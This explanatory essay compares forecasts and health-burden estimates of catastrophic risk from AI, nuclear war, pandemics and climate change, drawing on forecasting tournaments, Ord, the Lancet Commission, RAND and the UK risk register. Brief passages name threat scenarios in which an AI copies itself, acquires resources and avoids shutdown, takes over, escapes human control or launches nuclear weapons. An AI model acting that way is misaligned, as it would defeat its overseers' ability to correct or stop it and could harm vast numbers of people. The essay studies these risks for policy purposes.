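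In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the probability at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests showed that a model had already done so by April 2025. The experts also thought that safeguards could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%. These numbers are still judgements, and 100,000 deaths is far below the thresholds for a global catastrophe. But the study links the probability to a measurable ability, so people can revise their estimates when AI gains that ability.

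### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more ambitious attempt to get good forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of either experts or superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they also read another team's reasoning. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

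Forecasters can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the reward. Survival is also weak evidence of which forecaster is more accurate. If one person gives extinction a 3% chance and another gives it 0.38%, their probabilities of survival are 97% and 99.62%, so survival favours the second person by a factor of only 1.03. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue more broadly that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions, because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

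For questions about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn points by predicting what other forecasters will say. The method has some experimental support. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives and found that those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those rewarded according to real outcomes, and that both groups did better than a control group. But the researchers could check accuracy only on questions whose answers became known, and the result may not hold for extinction in 2100.

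These are the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity within five years and extinction leaves fewer than 5,000 people:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

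The organisers left pathogens out of the main tournament because some of their funders feared that discussing them would spread dangerous ideas. They asked about pathogens afterwards in a single survey, without debate. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance of catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and 1% from a natural one. The figures for extinction were 0.01% for an engineered pathogen and 0.0018% for a natural one. Hadshar's table has no forecast for climate change.

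The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. Dividing the extinction figures by the catastrophe figures suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. These percentages are only a rough guide, because a ratio of medians may differ from the median ratio. The forecasters' written arguments help to explain the difference between AI and nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere and spare many remote places, whereas some forecasters thought an AI system might keep improving and find new ways to kill people. Others replied that millions of people live in places where killing them would take an AI system a lot of effort and gain it little.

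The experts rated AI a greater risk than nuclear weapons at both thresholds. However, the AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear figures from 13 nuclear specialists, so each group was judging its own subject. People who think a technology may end the world are also more likely to choose to study that danger. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of effective altruism, a movement that has long worked on extinction risks. About half of the experts who signed up dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually willing to take extreme scenarios seriously.

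The superforecasters are not neutral judges either. They did better at reciprocal scoring, and the best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth put extinction from AI at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, but that fifth was only five people. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting one another's answers, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together, so a high score could reflect familiarity more than insight. Beard and colleagues add that superforecasters are considerably less successful at forecasting events more than a year away.

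The totals are another reason to treat the small numbers cautiously. Superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to 0.47%, but their median for all causes was 1%. The separate medians need not sum to the overall one, and some of the gap may come from dangers that weren't listed. But the gap, 0.53 percentage points, is larger than their median for AI.

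### Why debate did not close the gap

The organisers hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups together, but few people changed their minds. Some participants blamed the format, describing teams of a dozen or so mostly anonymous people, hastily written notes, and feedback that often took more than a week to arrive. Several lost motivation. A better format would probably have improved the discussions, though it is less clear that it would have led to agreement.

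Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that disagreement about AI risk may persist because people look for support for what they already believe. Two people who carefully weigh the same evidence should move closer together, but people who reason this way need not, especially if nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't show that the worried participants were wrong, since a person could reasonably expect a few ordinary years followed by a disaster.

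In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The two groups looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

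Both sides thought very capable AI was likely before 2100. They disagreed more about how quickly the world would change afterwards and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The sceptics pointed out that large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect, while the concerned group thought AI might break this pattern. No single event before 2030 is likely to settle whether it will.

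Over a longer period the groups were much closer. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) notes that even some sceptics saw a real chance of an AI catastrophe within 1,000 years, defined as extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, and someone who expects the danger in 2300 has good reason to spend the next few decades differently from someone who expects it in 2035.

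### How the forecasts have done so far

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more badly. The figures below are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
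|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts were further off than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much. The experts' greater accuracy about AI does not show that they are also right about extinction, because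 they expected faster change in both fields and were closer to the truth in only one.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of extending the current trend. The institute found no relationship between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of any long-term risk.

The errors about AI give the superforecasters a reason to raise their estimates, because the arrival of advanced AI is one step towards an AI catastrophe. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour entirely would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the participating superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. This suggests that a superforecaster who became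 certain that such AI would arrive by 2070 would need to multiply the old estimate by four or five, and would still be well below the experts. Faster progress is not evidence of whether AI would be hostile or whether people could stop it.

### Ord's estimates and Thorstad's criticisms

The most widely quoted comparison of these risks is a table in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives one author's judgement about existential catastrophe over the next 100 years. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 are shown for comparison:

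| Risk | Ord | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (AI of any kind for the superforecasters) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 260 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,350 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | No forecast |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 1 in 100 |

The two columns give similar estimates for nuclear war. They differ by a factor of 26 for AI and more than 300 for engineered pandemics, the two risks that depend most on future technology. Part of the difference comes from definitions, because Ord also counts a permanent collapse or AI takeover that leaves people alive, while the superforecasters do not. The definitions are unlikely to account for all of the gap for pandemics, since a virus cannot take over as an AI might.

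Ord's estimate of a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe from AI starts from the view, common among AI researchers when he wrote, that AI had about an even chance of surpassing people at nearly everything within a century. The estimate therefore implies a 1-in-5 chance of catastrophe if that happens. Researchers now expect such AI sooner, which would raise the total if the 1 in 5 stayed the same. Evidence for the 1 in 5 is much harder to find.

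David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises estimates like these in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*. He objects that Ord examines the main ways in which warming could end humanity, finds none of them convincing, and still puts the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000. Thorstad finds the support for the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics very weak, given how many specialists doubt that a pathogen could kill everyone. He also thinks Carlsmith needs a much stronger argument that capable AI systems would seek power on the scale required. He believes that people who make extraordinary claims should supply the evidence, and that a long discussion followed by a number can make the evidence seem stronger than it is.

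Ord warns in his book that his figures are meant to show the right order of magnitude and that each could easily be three times too high or too low. He prefers rough numbers to words such as "small" or "serious", which readers interpret in very different ways. His figure for climate change also allows for mechanisms that nobody has yet identified. Defenders of high estimates for AI argue that a lack of proof of danger is not evidence of safety, particularly for a technology without precedent.

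These replies justify giving a number, but not the particular numbers Ord gave. An unknown mechanism could equally support a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000 for climate change. Thorstad's criticism is strongest for engineered pandemics, where Ord's estimate is about a hundred times the superforecasters' even after allowing for a threefold error. The criticism gives weaker support to Thorstad's own tiny figure for AI, because doubts about an argument for danger do not by themselves make the danger extremely unlikely.

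Ord's figures also assume that humanity will respond to the risks. He expects people to take them more seriously as they grow, and writes that his estimates would be substantially higher if he assumed that people carried on as before. A government that reads his 1 in 10 as the risk of doing nothing will therefore underestimate that risk, by his estimate. Beard and colleagues, however, generally assume in their review that people will go on reducing risks about as much as they do now.

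## Putting unlike risks on one scale of lost life

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction, and AI and nuclear weapons rank differently on the two. Multiplying each probability by the number of people who would die combines them into one figure for each risk, its expected deaths.

### Expected deaths

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive, that a catastrophe kills 10% of them (800 million) and that extinction kills everyone. Every extinction also meets the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The first step is therefore to subtract the probability of extinction from that of catastrophe, which leaves the probability of a catastrophe with survivors. For AI, the superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, a difference of 1.75%:

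(1.75% × 800 million) + (0.38% × 8 billion) = 14 million + 30.4 million ≈ 44 million

The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, a difference of 9%:

(9% × 800 million) + (3% × 8 billion) = 72 million + 240 million = 312 million

The same steps give the expected deaths by 2100 from the other risks:

| Risk | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 44 million | 312 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 37 million | 104 million |
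| Natural pathogens | 8 million | – |
| Engineered pathogens | 7 million | – |

The superforecasters' figure of 44 million expected deaths is an average over many possible futures, not a prediction that AI will kill that many people. In about 98% of those futures, AI causes no catastrophe of this size.

On the superforecasters' figures, AI ranks slightly ahead of nuclear weapons because extinction contributes about two-thirds of its total. This order could change because it relies on a toll of 800 million, the lowest that counts as a catastrophe. If the average catastrophe with survivors killed more than about 14% of humanity, nuclear weapons would overtake AI. A large nuclear war could easily kill more than that if the models of nuclear famine are right. On the experts' figures, AI stays ahead whatever the average toll, if it is the same for both risks.

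Subtracting one median from another also gives only a rough result, because the person with the median forecast for catastrophe may not be the one with the median forecast for extinction, so the difference may not match anybody's opinion. A median is also unaffected by how extreme the highest forecasts are. Suppose five people put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 2% and 20%. The median is 0.4%, which implies 32 million expected deaths, but the mean is 4.5%, which implies 360 million. Someone who gives all five people equal weight should use the mean, while someone who suspects that the fifth has made a mistake has a reason to prefer the median.

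The table also leaves out every disaster that kills less than 10% of humanity, which includes every pandemic of the past century. Another Lancet Commission estimated a 23% chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, killing more than 25 million people, within a decade (reported in Joi, 2024, *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*). That is at least 5.75 million expected deaths in ten years, while the table has only 8 million from natural pathogens for the whole period to 2100.

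Another weakness of counting deaths is that it treats them all alike. Long-term illnesses such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes kill more than 43 million people every year, according to Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar (2026), in *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19*. That is about as many deaths as the superforecasters expect from AI over the rest of the century. But about 25 million of those who die from these illnesses each year are 70 or older, whereas an extinction would also kill every child. A death count also leaves out people who survive with blindness, chronic pain or depression.

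### Years of healthy life

Health economists deal with both problems by counting DALYs, or lost years of healthy life. The total has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + (years lived with an illness × its severity)

Severity runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. If one person dies with 50 years left to live, and another lives for 20 years with an illness of severity 0.2, the death counts as 50 DALYs and the illness as 4. Researchers base the severity weights on surveys in which people compare health conditions, so the weights are partly value judgements. The weights matter much more for depression than for nuclear war, where most of the loss comes from deaths.

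For a government, the total loss is often less useful than the part it can do something about. This is the amenable loss, which is the gap between a plausible bad future and a plausible good one:

amenable loss = DALYs in the plausible worst scenario − DALYs in the plausible best scenario

Suppose, with invented figures, that one hazard will cause the loss of 5 billion DALYs at best and 7 billion at worst, while another will cause no loss at best and a loss of 3 billion at worst. The first hazard does more harm in either case, but its amenable loss, the difference between its best and worst cases, is only 2 billion DALYs, compared with 3 billion for the second.

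### How the Lancet Commission chose its threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health made the largest attempt to measure the risk from AI on this scale, and published its findings in October 2026. The medical journal *The Lancet* convened the commission's 35 specialists. Its co-chairs were Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

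AI was a late addition to the project. Murray's announcement, in IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, and left room for other threats that might emerge. ChatGPT had been released about two weeks earlier. *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary by the American think tank CSIS of its later interview with him, calls malicious use of AI a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account.

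The commissioners began with hundreds of possible threats and sorted them into a pyramid. El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* describes its levels:

| Level | Requirement | Number of threats |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction potential | Could end humanity before 2100 | 2 |
| Major catastrophic threats | More than 1 billion DALYs by 2100 if current trends continue, and realistic ways for policy to reduce the loss | 15 |
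| Important causes | More than 500 million DALYs by 2100 | 99 |
| Other causes | None | All the rest |

The top level contains nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI. NDTV's *Lancet Identifies 17 Global Threats To Human Health, Urges Governments To Act* lists the 15 threats below it: air pollution, drug-resistant infections, childhood malnutrition, climate change, conventional war, cuts to health aid, alcohol, high blood pressure, income inequality, poor education, natural pandemics, obesity, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Famine and forced displacement have no separate rows, because famine appears as a result of nuclear war and displacement as a harm of conventional war.

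This list counts a threat as catastrophic if its toll reaches a billion DALYs within 75 years, even if no single year is disastrous. High blood pressure therefore qualifies. A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of the COVID-19 pandemic, but spread evenly over 75 years it is about 13 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of what the world already loses each year to illness and early death.

The Commission's list covers 17 large threats on which it thinks more effort would help, so some larger causes of death are missing. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the commissioners left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are unlikely this century and hard to prevent. They left out ischaemic heart disease (blocked arteries of the heart) and several cancers because governments already spend heavily on them. Ischaemic heart disease accounted for about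 188 million DALYs in 2021. At that rate it would account for 14 billion by 2100, which is more than the Commission's figure for AI. The Commission also excluded mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because Murray thought it too early to include them.

### What the Commission found

If current trends continue, the world will lose about 246 billion DALYs to disease and injury between 2025 and 2100, according to Origo's *Megnevezték a két fenyegetést, amely az emberiség végét okozhatja* (2026). The Commission then estimated how much policy could reduce the loss from each threat. Most of the figures below come from *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, on the blog of the Italian comedian and politician Beppe Grillo (beppegrillo.it). The climate change figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats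 That Could Shape Humanity’s Future*.

| Threat | Amenable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Range (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Poor education | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.5–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.3–13.0 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.3 | 6.4–10.6 |
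| Climate change (1.8°C of warming instead of 4.4°C) | 1.89 | – |

Press accounts of the paper disagree about obesity. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports that the losses from AI are about the same as those from obesity and natural pandemics, although the figure for obesity, 23.1 billion, is more than twice the 10.4 billion for AI. Origo says the larger figure covers excess weight, unhealthy diets and lack of exercise together, so CNN may have used a figure for excess weight alone.

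The nuclear figure needs more caution. The blog gives the same number for poor mental health, and although it notes the similarity, a copying error is possible. It also reports that preventing nuclear war would avert about 133 million deaths. That implies 70 DALYs per death, more years than the average person has left to live. Illness among survivors and a high death rate among children could explain the difference, since both are likely in a famine.

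A global total also does not show who would bear the loss. About 3 billion of the 9.35 billion DALYs from nuclear conflict would fall on sub-Saharan Africa, which has no nuclear weapons. The region would suffer mainly because a war elsewhere would ruin harvests and stop food imports.

The figure of 10.4 billion DALYs for AI is about 3.7 times all the healthy life that the world lost to disease and injury in 2023. It is also about 49 times the loss from COVID-19 in 2021, the pandemic's worst year, and about 21 times the loss from the whole pandemic. But the figure covers 75 years, so it averages 139 million DALYs a year, or about 5% of the world's losses in 2023.

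### Where the figure for AI comes from

IHME has decades of health records for the familiar threats. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022-2050* describes the kind of model IHME uses. The researchers project income, schooling, birth rates and risk factors such as smoking and air pollution for each country, then calculate how these would change the death rate from each disease. They run the calculation 500 times with slightly different inputs and use the middle 95% of the results as the range of uncertainty.

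None of this works for AI because there has been "no malicious AI event of a truly global magnitude", as the Commission writes in a passage quoted by CNN. The Commission therefore relied on experts and superforecasters. In its report, one group of forecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4% and AI specialists put it at 3%, according to beppegrillo.it. After rounding, these figures match the medians from the 2022 tournament. If they are the same numbers, the estimate has the same weaknesses as that tournament.

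The press accounts do not set out the formula that turned these probabilities into DALYs, but a rough calculation shows what would produce a figure of that size. By the middle of the century the average person will be in their late thirties. On the long standard lifespan that DALY calculations use, such a person has about 50 years left. Multiplying the expected deaths from the tournament by 50 gives:

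- superforecasters: 44 million × 50 = 2.2 billion DALYs
- AI experts: 312 million × 50 = 15.6 billion DALYs

The Commission's 10.4 billion lies between the two, closer to the experts' result. The experts' result equals the top of the Commission's range, but this may be a coincidence because the 50 years is approximate. The calculation also assumes that good policy could avert the entire risk.

How AI compares with climate change therefore depends on whose forecasts are used. AI would account for only slightly more than climate change's 1.89 billion DALYs on the superforecasters' probabilities, but about eight times as many on the experts'. Better data on AI's health effects would hardly narrow this gap, because nearly all of it comes from the two groups' differing opinions about an event that has never happened.

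The category name "malicious use" is also misleading, because it suggests only criminals or terrorists. The Commission includes biological weapons and attacks on hospitals and banks, but Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes it adding "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". Loss of control could happen even if everyone who built and used the AI system meant well. A reader who takes the label literally might conclude that stopping criminals would avert the whole 10.4 billion.

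AI risk also overlaps with nuclear conflict, because the Commission lists the launch of nuclear weapons by AI as one way a nuclear war could start. Origo reports that the figures for different threats cannot simply be added, since one person can suffer from several of them.

The ranges mean different things for different threats. If IHME's model of obesity is sound, the amenable loss will probably be between 19.5 and 26.9 billion DALYs. For AI, the estimate of 10.4 billion is an average over possible futures, and the range from 0 to 15.6 billion describes uncertainty about that average. The actual loss from AI is unlikely to be anywhere near 10.4 billion. If no catastrophe happens, it will be close to zero. If AI killed all 9 billion people alive in the middle of the century, the loss would be about 450 billion, nearly 30 times the top of the Commission's range.

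### Is AI five times worse than climate change?

The figure for AI, 10.4 billion, is 5.5 times the figure for climate change, 1.89 billion. This doesn't show that AI is five times worse than climate change, though a headline writer could easily present it that way. According to Infobae, the Commission did not want its figures used as a ranking, although the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* advertised "A New Framework for Prioritizing Action" in its programme.

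The Commission's range for AI starts at zero, so its estimate allows for AI causing less loss of life than climate change. The figure for climate change is also incomplete. Infobae reports that it covers factors such as extreme heat and air pollution, but that the Commission could not fully quantify the effects of drought, water shortages, crop losses and displacement. Some of these could be among the deadliest effects of severe warming. *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary*, a study that uses AI to forecast disease, likewise finds that researchers have not adequately measured climate change's share of the world's ill health. The figure for AI has the opposite problem, because a forecaster asked about extinction can include every route to it, even those nobody has thought of.

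The two figures also measure different fractions of the harm. The climate change figure is the difference in loss between 4.4°C and 1.8°C of warming, so it excludes any loss that happens in both futures. High temperatures already caused 11.7 million DALYs in 2019, according to *Beyond the 1.5°C planetary boundary*. If that continued unchanged until 2100, the total would be nearly 0.9 billion, and none of it would appear in the Commission's figure. For AI, the best plausible future presumably has no catastrophe at all, so the amenable loss is close to the whole expected loss.

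The 10.4 billion figure also leaves out AI's benefits. The commissioners describe AI's potential to improve health as enormous, but if AI helped to cure common cancers, the years of life saved would not reduce the figure. Counting only harm is reasonable in a study of threats, because people can prevent biological attacks without giving up better medicine. However, the figure cannot show whether AI as a whole will be good or bad for health.

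The cut-off in 2100 considerably lowers the figure for climate change. Carbon dioxide emitted this century will keep the world warmer for many centuries, and ice sheets will still be melting long after 2100. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*, reads the Commission as treating climate change as a real extinction risk in later centuries, a risk that would fall outside the period the Commission measured.

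A conversion factor from environmental accounting shows how much the cut-off might matter. *The carbon footprint of external beam radiotherapy*, a study of the emissions from cancer treatment, uses a model in which every 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide costs one DALY. The model counts a year of healthy life lost in 500 years the same as one lost today. At the usual estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the difference between 1.8°C and 4.4°C is about 5,800 billion tonnes:

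5,800 billion tonnes ÷ 80 tonnes per DALY ≈ 72 billion DALYs

On this measure, the life lost to climate change would be about 38 times the Commission's figure, and seven times its figure for AI. The result is very rough. It rests on assumptions labelled "egalitarian" in the model, which are more pessimistic than the alternatives. The calculation ignores other greenhouse gases, and nobody knows how well people will cope with heat in 2500. It also extends the period for climate change but not for AI. Still, changing only the period and the accounting method reverses the order of the two risks.

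Extending the period is harder for AI, because its worst outcome is human extinction. DALYs count only losses to people who are born. If everyone died in 2060, the total would include the remaining years of the people alive then, but not the lives of later generations. Using DALYs therefore in effect values those later lives at zero, although how much they should count is an ethical question.

A total of DALYs can make a smaller population look like an improvement. El Espectador reports that part of the benefit the Commission attributes to better education comes from lower birth rates. Fewer people have less illness in total, even if each person is no healthier. This matters little in a study of schooling, but the same reasoning gives absurd results for extinction. The world is on course to lose about 3.3 billion DALYs a year, so an analyst who subtracted the total for one future from the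 total for another would credit extinction in 2060 with preventing about 130 billion DALYs of ordinary disease by 2100.

The commissioners seem to have recognised that this kind of average is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. According to El Espectador, they advise giving special attention to the two extinction risks, even though the central estimates for those risks are lower than those for obesity, education and inequality.

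## Comparing risks whose probabilities cannot be trusted

The Lancet Commission had to rely on forecasters' probabilities to put AI on the same scale as climate change. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which two US agencies commissioned to meet a requirement of the 2022 Act, mostly avoids this step. It compares AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

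### RAND's comparison

The RAND team, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could lead to a catastrophe, what the consequences would be, how the risk might change over the next decade, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence was. They considered four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, as a rough order of magnitude
- damage to the ecosystems on which people depend
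- disruption of economies and governments
- reduced human capability, such as poorer health or less control over one's surroundings

They counted more than deaths because an event that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it brought society to a halt. The fourth category would cover the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The team gave two reasons for not basing the comparison on probabilities. First, the evidence for many of them is thin, because an AI catastrophe has never happened and super-eruptions are rare and happened long ago. Careful questioning of experts can sometimes make up for missing evidence, but the team expected it to be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. Second, the hazards arise in such different ways that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

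Willis and colleagues did report estimates where they could:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Change in risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Apparently rising, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones | Rising |
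| Pandemic | No single figure | Strong that natural ones will increase, little on engineered ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Rising |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on global effects | Constant or falling |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |

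The team thought the risk from AI was probably increasing, but they were too uncertain to say by how much. They pointed out that low confidence in an estimate means only that the estimate could easily change, not that the probability is low.

The cyber-range tests and breaches of 2026 have since supplied some of the missing evidence, but only about the first steps towards a catastrophe.

The comparison also takes benefits into account, which the Lancet Commission's figures leave out. Willis and colleagues use "net risk" to mean the risk that remains after accounting for a hazard's benefits and any protective measures. The concept matters for AI but hardly at all for asteroids, which have no benefits.

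The team was less convincing on preparation. They listed no measures for response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows what form it would take. Yet they suggested stockpiling high-voltage transformers in case a solar storm damages the electricity grid, and these would also be useful after an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

### How the UK scores its risks

Governments that have to compare dozens of risks often score each one. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is the public version of a more detailed internal assessment. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register has 95 entries, made up of 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

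For each entry, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the event that is still plausible. They then score its likelihood:

| Likelihood score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

The impact score runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). It reflects the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen scores 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

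AI as a whole has no score of this kind because the UK government treats it as a chronic risk, a continuous problem that gradually damages the economy, security or way of life. Acute risks are separate events, such as floods and terrorist attacks, that need an emergency response. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks under seven themes. BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* lists AI's use and capability as one of four risks under the technology and cyber security theme.

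In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the existing register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The guide to the July edition still uses AI as an example of a chronic risk.

Classifying AI as a chronic risk has advantages. AI affects many other risks, and officials who update the register must show how chronic risks make acute events worse. According to the guide, for example, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Counting those attacks only under cyber also avoids counting the same harm twice. But "chronic" poorly describes an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days. The government already treats climate change as a chronic risk while giving floods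 and heatwaves their own acute entries. It could likewise keep AI as a chronic risk and give a loss-of-control incident its own acute entry.

### Where a risk matrix goes wrong

The UK government plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Risks nearest the corner where both scores are high appear most important. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

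Suppose that a global register used the UK's likelihood scores and gave an impact score of 4 to any event that would kill between 1 and 10 million people. With invented figures, an epidemic and a war might compare like this:

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 6% | 1.5 million | 4 | 4 | 90,000 |
| War | 4% | 9 million | 3 | 4 | 360,000 |

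The epidemic ranks higher on the matrix because it has the same impact score as the war and a higher likelihood score, even though the war has four times the expected deaths. The matrix gives 1.5 million and 9 million deaths the same score, but it gives 4% and 6% different scores because they fall on either side of a boundary.

Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when the more likely risks tend to be less severe. Global catastrophes often follow this pattern. The top impact category also has no upper limit, so in this imaginary register a disaster that killed 20 million people would score 5, and so would human extinction. If the first had a probability of 3% and the second 0.15%, their likelihood scores would be 3 and 1. The matrix would rank the smaller disaster well above extinction, although extinction would account for 20 times as many expected deaths (12 million compared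 with 600,000).

The UK's method also makes it harder to compare AI with other hazards because it uses two timescales. Officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change faster. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years therefore scores 3, and a flood with a 6% chance over five years scores 4, even though the attack is more likely in any one year (about 2% compared with 1.2%). Officials would likewise assess an AI-assisted attack over two years and an accidental AI failure over five.

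The reasonable worst case also leaves out highly unlikely extremes. Leaving them out helps a hospital decide how many beds to prepare, but for heavy-tailed risks such as epidemics and wars, the extremes account for much of the expected harm.

A risk matrix can separate risks that differ greatly in both likelihood and impact, and it may help officials notice a danger they have neglected. It is much less reliable for deciding which of several catastrophic risks should take priority.

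### What a survey rank measures

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks AI 30th of 33 risks over two years and fifth over ten. The rankings come from a survey of more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations. They rated the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum ranked the risks by a simple average of the scores.

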